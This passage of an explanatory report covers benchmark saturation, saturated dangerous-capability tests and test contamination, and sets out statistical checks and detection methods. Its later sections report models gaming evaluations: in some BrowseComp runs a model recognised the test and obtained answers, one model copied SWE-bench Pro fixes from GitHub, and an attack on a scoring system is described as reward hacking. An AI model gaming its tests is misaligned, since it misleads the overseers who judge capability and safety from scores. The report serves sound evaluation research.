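| | Sample size shrunk to √500, or about 22 | Full sample size of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 12.2 points | 2.6 points |
| R | 0.33 | 1.55 |
| Index | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Saturation | High | Low |

The reduced sample makes the index less sensitive to real differences. If the scores were 82% and 76%, an ordinary test would find the six-point gap statistically significant, but the index would still be 0.78.

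Using the full sample size also has a problem, because the gap between first and fifth place is the widest among the five models, and chance alone makes it fairly large. If five equally good models had independent scores, the best would on average finish about 1.6 standard errors ahead of the worst. In the example R is 1.55, so an index of 0.09 is no evidence that the benchmark still separates the models.

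Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their saturation index depends on the choices behind it. Using the full sample size barely changed the order of the 60 benchmarks (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands. Comparing the top-ranked model with the third instead of the fifth left 48% in the same band. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for deciding whether a particular one has saturated.

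The index also doesn't test the second condition, closeness to the ceiling, because Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best observed score for the ceiling. The best model is therefore at the ceiling by definition. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models scored only about 79%. The researchers themselves describe this as stagnation.

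GPQA Diamond is another example. The top five scores in their data run from 82.9% to 87.7%, which gives an index of about 0.88 for its 198 questions. (Their table lists 564 questions, which would give 0.80, still in the high band.) By August 2026 the best published score had reached 94.1%, so those five scores weren't at the ceiling.

The formula assumes that a score is roughly a share of correct answers. Akhtar and colleagues warn that Elo ratings, pass@k and scores from judge models need their own error estimates. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies the index to seven writing benchmarks. Those results need more caution because writing quality is largely a matter of judgment.

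### Comparing two models item by item

A better way to check for a tie is to compare the models' answers to each item. Items that both models pass or both fail don't help to separate them, so the comparison uses only the items that one model passed and the other failed. If the models were equally good, each would win about half of these. The test statistic, from a method called McNemar's test, is

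z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

where b is the number of items that only the first model passed and c the number that only the second passed. As *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains, chance alone produces a z beyond 1 in either direction 32% of the time, which makes it very weak evidence. It produces one beyond 1.96 only 5% of the time, the conventional standard.

In the invented example, the first model passed 405 of the 500 items and the fifth passed 385. How strongly this suggests that the first model is better depends on how many items only one of the two passed.

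| Items with different results | Passed only by the first model | Passed only by the fifth model | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 80 | 50 | 30 | 2.2 |
| 160 | 90 | 70 | 1.6 |

The last row is close to what we would see if the two models' errors were independent. Real models' errors usually overlap more than that. If these two models disagreed on only 40 items, the benchmark would separate them clearly, despite its saturation index of 0.90.

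Someone who picks out the best and worst of five models has in effect made ten comparisons, since five models form ten pairs. A simple correction for this raises the z needed for significance from 1.96 to about 2.8. The 30–10 split is still significant at that threshold, but the 50–30 split isn't.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses the same kind of test to calculate how many items a benchmark needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap g between two models that disagree on a share d of the items,

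required items = 7.85 × (d − g²)/g²

If two models are 4 points apart and disagree on 8% of the items, as in the table's first row, the benchmark needs about 385 items, so 500 are enough. If they disagree on 16% with the same gap, it needs about 780. A 1-point gap would require about 6,300 items even with 8% disagreement.

Kotawala applied this to the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, comparing each with the one just below it. Even with 12,032 questions, the benchmark couldn't reliably detect four of the nine gaps. The number rose to six after accounting for correlation between a model's results within each of the 14 subjects. The models in those pairs may still differ in ability, but the benchmark is too small to show it reliably. It could still separate first place from tenth.

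Across 40 pairs of models on another leaderboard, comparing results item by item required less than half as many items for the typical pair as the formula that treats the two scores as independent. This comparison requires each model's result on every item, but many leaderboards publish only averages. Miller encourages developers to report the differences between pairs of models, the standard errors of those differences, and the correlation between the models' scores.

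The models' answers can also change from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for these comparisons, warns that when a model samples its words randomly, two of its own runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. It is safer, especially for agents, to run each model several times, average its results on each item and then subtract one model's averages from the other's. McNemar's formula doesn't apply to these averages, but dividing the mean difference by its standard error gives a comparable z.

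### Estimating the ceiling

If the benchmark can't separate the models, the next step is to find out how much room they have left to improve. Faulty answer keys and tests often keep the highest achievable score below 100%, and the best place to look for them is among the items that all the top models fail. Suppose the five models in the example all fail the same 60 of the 500 items, and experts find that 50 of those are faulty. A flawless model would then score about 90%. The best model scored 81%, nine points lower, so if the models are tied, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated. If the best model had scored 89%, it would be saturated.

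This estimate may be too high. For some faulty items, the answer key is wrong and at least one model gives the same wrong answer, so these items don't appear among those that every model fails. Experts should therefore also check a random sample of the other items. If 5% of the other 440 were faulty, the ceiling would fall from 90% to about 86%.

The estimated ceiling can also be too low, because a model may pass an item that reviewers consider impossible. This happened on SWE-bench Verified, where later models scored above the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit. A score above an audited ceiling is a reason to check for leaked answers.

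### Harder subsets and scores over time

Some groups of items in a saturated benchmark may still separate models. Akhtar and colleagues recommend publishing scores by subskill, since a single average can hide differences. Two models that tie on a general science exam may score very differently in organic chemistry.

Removing the easy items doesn't add information, though. In the example with 40 disagreements, both models passed 375 of the 500 items. If an evaluator drops those 375, the scores change from 81% and 77% to 24% and 8%. The gap is four times as large, but z is still 3.2, because it depends only on the 40 items where the models disagree. To learn more, the evaluator would need new items like those 40.

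Searching for a subset after seeing the results can also create a difference that isn't real. If two equally good models take a test with 14 subjects, there is about a 51% chance that at least one subject will show a significant difference at the usual 5% level. To avoid this, evaluators can choose the subset using half of the items and test the difference on the other half, or choose it using older models' results.

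A plot of scores over time can show when a benchmark began to lose its usefulness. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) plots the highest score so far on each of 14 benchmarks, using 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. It compares how well a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve fit the data. It also measures the spread of scores among models released at about the same time, which shrinks towards zero as a benchmark saturates.

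A plateau in the top score doesn't by itself show that a benchmark has saturated. The best accuracy on ImageNet was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the following year, according to Stanford HAI. Models may have reached the benchmark's ceiling, or progress may have stalled below it. The spread of scores between models can also mislead, because it depends on which models the evaluators chose. Adding one weak model can make a nearly useless benchmark look useful.

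The line can also go flat because developers have stopped publishing scores, as several have for MMLU and MATH-500. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may drop a benchmark to save money or because its model did badly, so a lack of new scores doesn't prove saturation. Before interpreting a plateau, a reader should check that the plot includes the newest models.

### How common is saturation, and why does it happen?

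Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 benchmarks and found that 29 had high or very high saturation. They took most of the 60 from major developers' reports, choosing only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports. Twenty-three researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, languages, answer format and other features.

The index doesn't measure how close scores are to the ceiling, so the 29 benchmarks include stagnated ones as well as saturated ones. The count also depends on the reduced sample size and would probably be lower with the full one. The study does show that the top models' scores were close together on many popular benchmarks in 2025.

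When all the features were analysed together, age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks had higher indices, perhaps because developers had spent longer tuning their models to them. But the trend is modest. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend in the index wasn't statistically significant on its own. The study also can't show whether tuning caused the trend or whether older benchmarks were easier from the start.

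The link with size is at least partly built into the index, because more items give a smaller standard error. The same scores of 81% and 77% have an index of 0.90 with 500 items and 0.62 with 10,000. Larger benchmarks detect smaller differences, but that follows from basic statistics, and the study adds little independent evidence for it.

Akhtar and Reuel list private test sets among the "myths" about preventing saturation, but their comparison includes 56 public benchmarks and only 4 private ones. If keeping a test private halved the risk of saturation, about one of the four would have saturated instead of two. Chance could easily hide a difference that small, so the result is consistent with either no benefit or a large one.

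The 28 benchmarks with a fixed choice of answers and the 31 with open-ended answers were similar in age and had similar levels of saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed to last longer than English-only ones, but they were also younger, averaging 33 months compared with 49. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but they may also be harder, so the data don't show whether expertise itself makes the difference.

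Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked items, were more saturated than the rest. They were also almost two years older on average, and an old, popular benchmark has had more people looking for faults in it.

### When saturation means mastery

Saturation can be good news. When the best models all score near the ceiling of a valid benchmark that covers the task well and has sound items, they have probably mastered the task. There is then no reason to make the test harder just to rank them again.

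In the study's data, the top five models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, so each failed only four to nine problems. Models that had mastered the material would be expected to score this high, but Akhtar and colleagues also list contamination as a known problem with MATH-500, so the scores alone can't rule out that the models remembered some of the solutions.

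A saturated benchmark can also miss differences that matter in use. Suppose one model fails 1% of problems of some kind and another fails 0.1%. On a benchmark of 500 such problems, the first would fail about five and the second none or one, a difference that chance could explain. Over 100,000 real requests of this kind, the first would make about 1,000 mistakes and the second about 100.

### When a safety test saturates

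Some tests are meant to show that a model can't do something dangerous. If the model fails tasks that are easier than a real attack, it probably can't carry out the attack either. Once it solves nearly every task, the test no longer supports that conclusion, because the score puts a lower limit on the model's ability but no upper limit.

Claude Opus 4.6 saturated Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critical essay, reports that the model scored about 100% on Cybench and 66% on another cybersecurity test, CyberGym. Anthropic, which covers these tests in its *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, wrote that "we can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression". The 66% suggests that CyberGym still had some room to measure improvement, unless its real ceiling was far below 100%. Cybench had no room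 left, so when Claude Mythos Preview later scored 100% as well, the test couldn't show whether it was slightly or vastly more capable than Opus 4.6.

The essay also objects that Anthropic had no formal threshold for dangerous cyber ability. Without one, even an unsaturated test wouldn't have determined when the company needed stronger safeguards.

Harder tests again revealed some of the differences between strong models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its system card. But new tests may not stay useful for long. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning in Stanford's AI Index for 2026 that tests designed to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

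A nearly saturated test can produce only a very uncertain estimate. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on software tasks that the model completes about half the time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. People worried about dangerous abilities most need to know the upper end, which is so high because METR had few very long tasks.

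When a test could no longer set a limit on a model's abilities, METR relied partly on other evidence in its later reviews of Anthropic's models. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend and Anthropic had shared some supporting evidence.

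In its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, along with background knowledge of earlier models. METR used its own tests only as a supplement. In its review of Mythos 5.2, METR judged it "unlikely" that the model could fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit both summaries before METR approved them.

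These judgments may well be right, and an interview can reveal things that a benchmark can't. But outsiders can't repeat an interview as they can rerun a test, and the company that provides the evidence has an interest in the result. In the full title of their November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

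Without a decisive test, experts can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for automated AI research, because it was comparable to Mythos 5 and nowhere near replacing the company's research staff. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator Mowshowitz complained that the tests of autonomy were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was relying on "vibes".

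In November, Mowshowitz rejected Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). He cited METR's estimate that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times, as fast.

One biology test of Mythos 5.2, by contrast, is far from saturated. Teams of experts used the model to write research plans, and no plan so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model hadn't crossed the higher biology threshold, but asked what score would have shown that it had. To rule out a dangerous ability, a test needs tasks that the model can still fail and a threshold that the developer sets in advance.

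Harder tasks are expensive to add. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks that each take an expert 32 hours. Having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the work of designing the tasks. If nobody pays for that, the cautious choice is to assume that a model with a near-perfect score has the dangerous ability and apply the matching safeguards, even though some may be unnecessary.

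### A short checking procedure

1. Find the five best models' scores. Make sure they include the newest leading models and come from comparable test conditions.
2. Compare the first and fifth models item by item. A z above about 2.8 means that the benchmark still separates them, although neighbouring models may be tied. If only averages are available, use the saturation index as a rough warning.
3. If z is lower, calculate how many items it would take to detect the smallest gap that matters to you. The benchmark may simply be too small.
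4. Ask experts to check the items that all five models fail, plus a random sample of the rest, and estimate the ceiling.
5. If the models are tied and the best score is within its margin of error of the ceiling, treat the benchmark as saturated. If the best score is clearly lower, treat it as stagnated and test again when new models come out.
6. For a safety test, check whether the model still fails tasks that a dangerous model would pass. If it doesn't, the score can't rule out the danger.

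## How do test items reach a model, and how much do they raise its score?

Test items can reach a model in its training data, as exact copies, reworded versions or close imitations. They can also reach it during the test, for example through a web search. In experiments, the effect on the score has ranged from zero to about 70 points, depending mostly on how often an item appears in the training data and how much other training follows.

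### Exposure, memorisation and score inflation

Exposure means a test item was in the model's training data. Memorisation means the model retained enough to reproduce some of the text or the answer. Score inflation occurs only if memorisation helps the model pass items it would otherwise fail. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites a study by Magar and Schwartz in which models memorised test data but didn't always use it.

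Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, observed all three stages. They trained small language models from scratch on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test's 5,000 problems and solutions. A single copy made the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, but models trained on ten copies or fewer solved hardly any more problems than models trained on none. At about 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics.

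A simple formula relates exposure to inflation:

inflation = c × m × (1 − a)

Exposure to test items raises a model's score by c × m × (1 − a), where c is the share of items in the training data, a is the accuracy the model would have without exposure, and m is the share of exposed items it would otherwise fail but answers correctly from memory. OpenAI reported that 25% of HumanEval, its set of 164 programming problems, was in GPT-4's training data. If a model could solve 60% of a test with that much exposure unaided, and memory corrected a fifth of its failures on exposed items, its score would rise by 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 2 points. If it could solve only 10% unaided, the rise would be 4.5 points, because it would have more failures for memory to correct. The formula assumes that exposure to one item doesn't help with others, which isn't always true.

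### Five types of contamination

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort contamination by what would prevent it.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any wording | A public exam on a web page | Keep the test private |
| Derivative | The document behind the item | Published case reports behind a private genetics test | Write items that combine several sources |
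| Temporal | The outcome the item asks about | A "prediction" of a discovery made before training ended | Ask about events after training |
| Distributional | Many items with the same pattern | Word problems that differ only in names and numbers | Vary the items and compare scores |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | A solution that an agent finds online | Restrict access and read the transcripts |

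Whether the middle three count as contamination depends on what the test should measure. Knowing published cases should raise a model's score on a test of medical knowledge, but not on a test of reasoning about unfamiliar cases.

Exact copies of test items can remain in training data even after developers filter for them. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in data from a late stage of training. The Olmo team had filtered its data for test items and was using ZebraLogic to report the model's performance. The team has since fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the team publishes its training data, which most leading developers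 don't do.

### Reworded and translated questions

Developers usually search their training data for strings of text that match test items. GPT-3's filter checked for 13 matching words in a row, and GPT-4's for 50 matching characters. A reworded question can pass such a filter, and the model can still learn the answer from it.

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured how much training on reworded test questions could raise a model's score. They had a language model reword the questions until a filter no longer recognised them, then trained open models on the reworded versions. The table shows scores on the original questions for models with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

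| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on reworded items | Trained on translated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 80.9% (Chinese) |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 48.2% (the programming language C) |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | Not tested |

These small models matched or beat GPT-4, which scored 67.0% on HumanEval. But their exposure to the test questions was extreme, and for MMLU they trained on the reworded test 16 times. The results show how much reworded questions can raise a score, though a few stray copies among trillions of words of training data would raise it far less.

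Spiesberger and colleagues looked for such items in real training data. They counted a training example as a near-duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one near-duplicate in the Olmo data they searched, as did 76% of the problems they used from the programming competition site Codeforces. When they ran these near-duplicates through published filters, including those of leading developers, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

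The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that sees many solutions to a common problem is partly just learning to program. For example, one MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, which anyone who learns Python from ordinary code will come across.

### Synthetic data and the GPQA Diamond case

Developers increasingly use one model to write training material for another, and the first model may reproduce test questions it was trained on. Yang and colleagues found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by GPT-3.5. They considered training on such data a risk for unintentional contamination.

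In July 2026, the German research consortium behind the new Soofi S model disclosed a similar problem. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) had first reported that the model scored 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 33.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture but different training data. The paper attributed the gain mainly to reasoning material in the later part of training. A revised report said that the training data contained lightly rephrased GPQA Diamond questions.

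The team had chosen which part of each dataset to use by its name. This probably explains the mistake, because GPQA's questions are distributed under the label "train", although the whole set is a test. The training curve showed no sign of the problem, as the model's score rose from 32.3% to 43.4% without a visible jump.

The 9.6-point lead over Nemotron is 19 of the 198 questions. Contamination could have raised the score by more or less than that, since the rest of the two models' training data also differs. If Soofi S had seen all the questions and would otherwise have matched Nemotron, memorization let it correctly answer about one in seven of the questions it would have failed. Soofi S still got more than half of the test wrong after training on rephrased versions of it.

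Those 19 questions had a large effect on the report's main chart. Its Capability Index averages five groups of results, each as a percentage of the best model's result, and one group consists only of GPQA Diamond. The best model scored 50.0% on it, so Soofi S received 86.8 points for this group. With Nemotron's score, Soofi S would have received 67.6, and its overall index would have been 3.8 points lower.

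GPQA also counted towards the English benchmark average, but with less weight. Soofi S's lead over Nemotron in that average fell from 1.8 points to 0.6 in the revision. The team also removed another group of tests, so GPQA accounts for only part of the drop.

Soofi S also beat Nemotron by 4.5 points on a German translation of GPQA Diamond. The English questions may have raised that score, as translated questions did in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but the model's extra training in German may also have raised it. The team now checks each dataset against a list of permitted parts and searches the final training data for strings that match its tests. The string search may still miss reworded questions.

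### Practising the test's format

Training on some of a benchmark's items can also raise a model's score on the others. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 on one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether it had learned anything more general. The table gives the results for exact copies and, for MBPP, near-duplicates.

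| Training items | Before | Half used for training | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| ZebraLogic, copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| MBPP, copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems written as stories, the model improved as much on the half of the items it hadn't seen as on the half it had. Remembered answers would have helped only with the items it had seen, so it must have learned how to handle this kind of problem. The training examples included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, which probably helped it learn this.

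Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gain didn't extend to the related benchmark. The evidence for that is weak, since the model scored close to chance on the benchmark related to MuSR before and after, and the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The MBPP near-duplicates raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, which looks like a real gain in programming skill.

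To test a more realistic amount of contamination, the researchers mixed 500 near-duplicates of MuSR items into 9,500 ordinary training examples. They used four near-duplicates for each of 125 items, a rate they had estimated from MBPP. The Olmo data they searched contained no near-duplicates of MuSR. After ten passes through the mixture, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on ordinary examples alone. However, ten passes meant training on variants of each item 40 times. For Olmo 3, part of the gap was also because the model trained without near-duplicates got worse.

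A gain of this kind is real if a user wants the model to solve more problems of the same type, but the score is misleading as a measure of general reasoning or as a comparison with a model that wasn't trained on such problems. Unequal training of this kind made the rankings in the train-before-test study disagree.

### Does later training erase the effect?

A model can forget what it learned from a test item as it trains on other material, which makes up most of its training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained models from scratch on web text mixed with questions from seven benchmarks. They repeated some questions 4, 12 or 144 times and left out 10,000 others for comparison. Each model in the table was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the standard "Chinchilla-optimal" amount.

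| Model size | Questions not seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42% | 48% | 57% | 96% |
| 774 million parameters | 49% | 65% | 81% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion parameters | 52% | 68% | 82% | 95% |

Repeating test questions more often in the training text raised scores further, but training on more text reduced this effect. For the smallest model, including a question 12 times raised the score by 18 points when the model was trained on twice the standard amount of text. At 15 times the standard amount, the effect was no longer detectable.

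The timing of exposure matters too, because the gains can fade with further training. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues put all the test questions in an early part of training. After further training on five times the standard amount of clean text, the smallest model had lost its advantage even on questions it had seen 144 times. They also took a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on several benchmarks, repeating each four times, which raised its scores by an average of 17 points. After 13% of its remaining training, only about 2 of those points were left.

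*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the findings that the gain grew with repetition and that models could lose it as training continued. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that adding fresh text weakened the effect of copies of the MATH test.

Many recent models train on more than ten times the standard amount of text, so they have probably forgotten test items that appeared only once or twice early in training. But forgetting offers little protection when the items appear near the end, because less training follows. For example, the ZebraLogic puzzles were in the data for one of Olmo 3's last training stages.

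*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect of exposing a model to test items late in training. The researchers further trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model, on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of six benchmarks. It averaged 53.3% on the six, compared with 42.5% when it was trained on 15,000 clean examples instead.

The effect differed widely between tests. The score on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 21.7% to 40.0%, while the score on another competition, AMC 2023, didn't change. Judging from the averages, the GPQA Diamond score rose from about 42% to 59%. Training on 1.2 million clean examples produced a higher average (61.2%) than training on the contaminated data, but a lower score on GPQA Diamond.

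### Contamination and reinforcement learning

Contamination can also make a useless training method look effective. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, improved its scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the experiment. Random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not that of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the prompt format, since the Qwen model had scored higher without the standard chat template even before this training. But it also seemed to have memorized some of the test questions. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 question, it completed the rest word for word 54.6%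 of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama.

Wu and colleagues then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards steadily improved performance on these problems, but training with random rewards didn't. They concluded that random rewards had only helped the model recall what it had already memorised.

The comparison is imperfect because long arithmetic expressions are a different task from the competition problems in MATH-500. Still, a researcher who tested only Qwen models on MATH-500 could have concluded that rewards don't need to be correct.

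### Answers found during the test

A model with web access can find answers that were never in its training data. OpenAI's BrowseComp benchmark contains 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's results after an improved check found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

In the multi-agent version of the test, the check flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent version, the improved check found three cases that the original had missed. Anthropic simply marked these wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In some runs, the model recognised the test and obtained its answers.

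Leaked answers thus had little effect on this score. Even if the model had failed all 11 questions the second time, it would have lost only 0.9 points. The effect was far greater on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, where one leading model had copied many of its solutions from GitHub. Those tasks come from open-source projects that already contain the fix, so an agent can look for it there.

Angulo and colleagues point out that this type of contamination is a property of a particular run, not of the benchmark. The makers of a benchmark can't guarantee a clean score, because they don't control what a later evaluator lets the model access. The evaluator has to record what the model could access for each result. None of the 41 company documents and research papers in their audit addressed all five types of contamination, though the two people who coded them often disagreed about details.

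It can be hard to establish what an agent obtained, and accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face disagree. According to OpenAI's first disclosure, its models reached an answer key. An independent investigation found that the attack targeted the scoring system, which would make it reward hacking.

### Does exposure matter on hard tests?

Developers have sometimes played down the effect of contamination. OpenAI concluded in its GPT-4 technical report that contamination "has very little effect on the reported results". One argument for this view is that a few copies of a test are a tiny part of the training data, and the model later forgets them. Another is that a hard problem needs a long solution, which is difficult to recall without a mistake.

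Schaeffer and colleagues' results support the second argument. At temperature 0, heavily contaminated models could recite even long solutions. At temperature 1, which makes word choices more random, accuracy fell by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400 tokens. Small errors compound over a long solution. A model with a 99% chance of recalling each token correctly has only a 2% chance of recalling all 400 correctly.

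Many hard tests require only a short answer. Each GPQA Diamond answer is a single letter, and most answers in Humanity's Last Exam are a number or a few words. A model that remembers the answer can get the question right without solving the problem or recalling the solution, however hard the problem is.

Exposure to test items doesn't always have a visible effect, even when researchers plant the items themselves. In *CleanScore* (2026), planted questions produced the expected advantage in only one of two model families. But most experiments with planted questions used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and model size can matter. In Bordt and colleagues' tests, four exposures added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion, when both trained on the same amount of text. Larger models usually train on more text, which weakens the effect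 of exposure, so it is unclear whether model size or the amount of text has the stronger influence at the largest scale.

The number of copies on the web also matters. A popular benchmark appears in code repositories, papers and discussions, so a model may see its items throughout training. Bordt and colleagues found that repetition spread across training had the strongest effect, stronger even than exposure at the end.

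Meta's report on Llama 3 estimated that contamination may have added up to 8 points on PIQA and 14 on HellaSwag, two tests of everyday common sense. The 70-billion-parameter version had trained on more than ten times the standard amount of text, and forgetting apparently still hadn't removed the whole effect. These estimates compare test items that overlap with the training data to items that don't, and the two groups may also differ in difficulty.

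Contamination can add at most 10 points to the score of a model that would get 90% without having seen any of the test. That hardly changes an estimate of the model's ability, but it is more than enough to change its rank when the leading models are a point or two apart.

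## How do you check whether a model has seen the test?

The best method depends on what the checker has access to. A developer can search its own training data for the test items. Outsiders usually can't, so they look for traces of the items in the model's probabilities, answers or scores. A strong positive result can be convincing, but no current method can prove that a model hasn't seen the test.

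| What the checker can see | Methods | Sign of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Searches for matching or similar text | The item or a close variant turns up |
| Token probabilities | Perplexity, Min-K%, the order test, CoDeC | The model finds the test's text unusually predictable |
| Answers | Truncated items, repeated questioning | The model recites text that nobody showed it |
| Scores | Twin tests, items from before and after training, altered items | The model does better on old items than on equally hard new ones |

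### Searching the training data

Most developers search the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, characters or tokens) that also appear in a test item. The right length is hard to choose. One GSM8K question, about a man who writes letters to his friends, has 20 words, and all eight of its 13-word runs contain the ninth word, "friends". If a copy in the training data has "cousins" instead, a filter that requires 13 consecutive matching words, like GPT-3's, will miss it. Eleven of the question's 16 five-word runs would still match, but a five-word filter also flags many unrelated texts that happen to share a common phrase.

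*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes several refinements. For Llama 2, Meta measured the share of a test item's tokens that fell within runs matching the training data, allowing up to four mismatches per run. For its PaLM model, Google flagged an item if at least 70% of its eight-word runs appeared in the training data.

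A match also doesn't prove that a model has seen the test. GPT-3's developers found matches for nearly all of SQuAD 2.0, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles, but a model may have read those articles without seeing the test's questions or answers.

To find reworded items, developers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and flag pairs of texts whose embeddings are very similar. For the training dataset Open-Platypus, the threshold was 80% similarity. Any threshold produces some errors, because two unrelated word problems about a bakery may have more similar embeddings than a question and its translation. Yang and colleagues, who trained models on reworded tests, therefore added a second step in which GPT-4 checks whether the closest matches are the same question.

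*IronLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for robots and other devices, combines both kinds of search. Its developers searched the main training data for five-word runs from the test items, giving rare runs more weight, and used embeddings to compare the fine-tuning data with test items. They counted a fine-tuning example as contaminated only if it had the same meaning as a test item and asked for the same thing. But they didn't run the embedding search on the main training data, so they could have missed reworded test questions there.

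Even a perfect search of the training data shows only whether a model was exposed to the test, not how much that exposure changed its score. Outsiders can rarely do such a search. In *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025) looked up the top ten models on one leaderboard in October 2024 and found that no developer had disclosed its training data.

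### Reading the model's probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Anyone who can download a model can read these probabilities, and some companies provide them for models they host. Training on a text makes its tokens more probable, so unusually high probabilities may mean that the text was in the training data.

Perplexity is the simplest measure. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. A low value may indicate memorisation, but simple or formulaic text also has low perplexity.

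Shi and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) with a method called Min-K%. It rests on the idea that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a memorised text contains fewer. The checker finds the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and averages their logarithms:

Min-K% score = average of log p over the least probable k% of tokens

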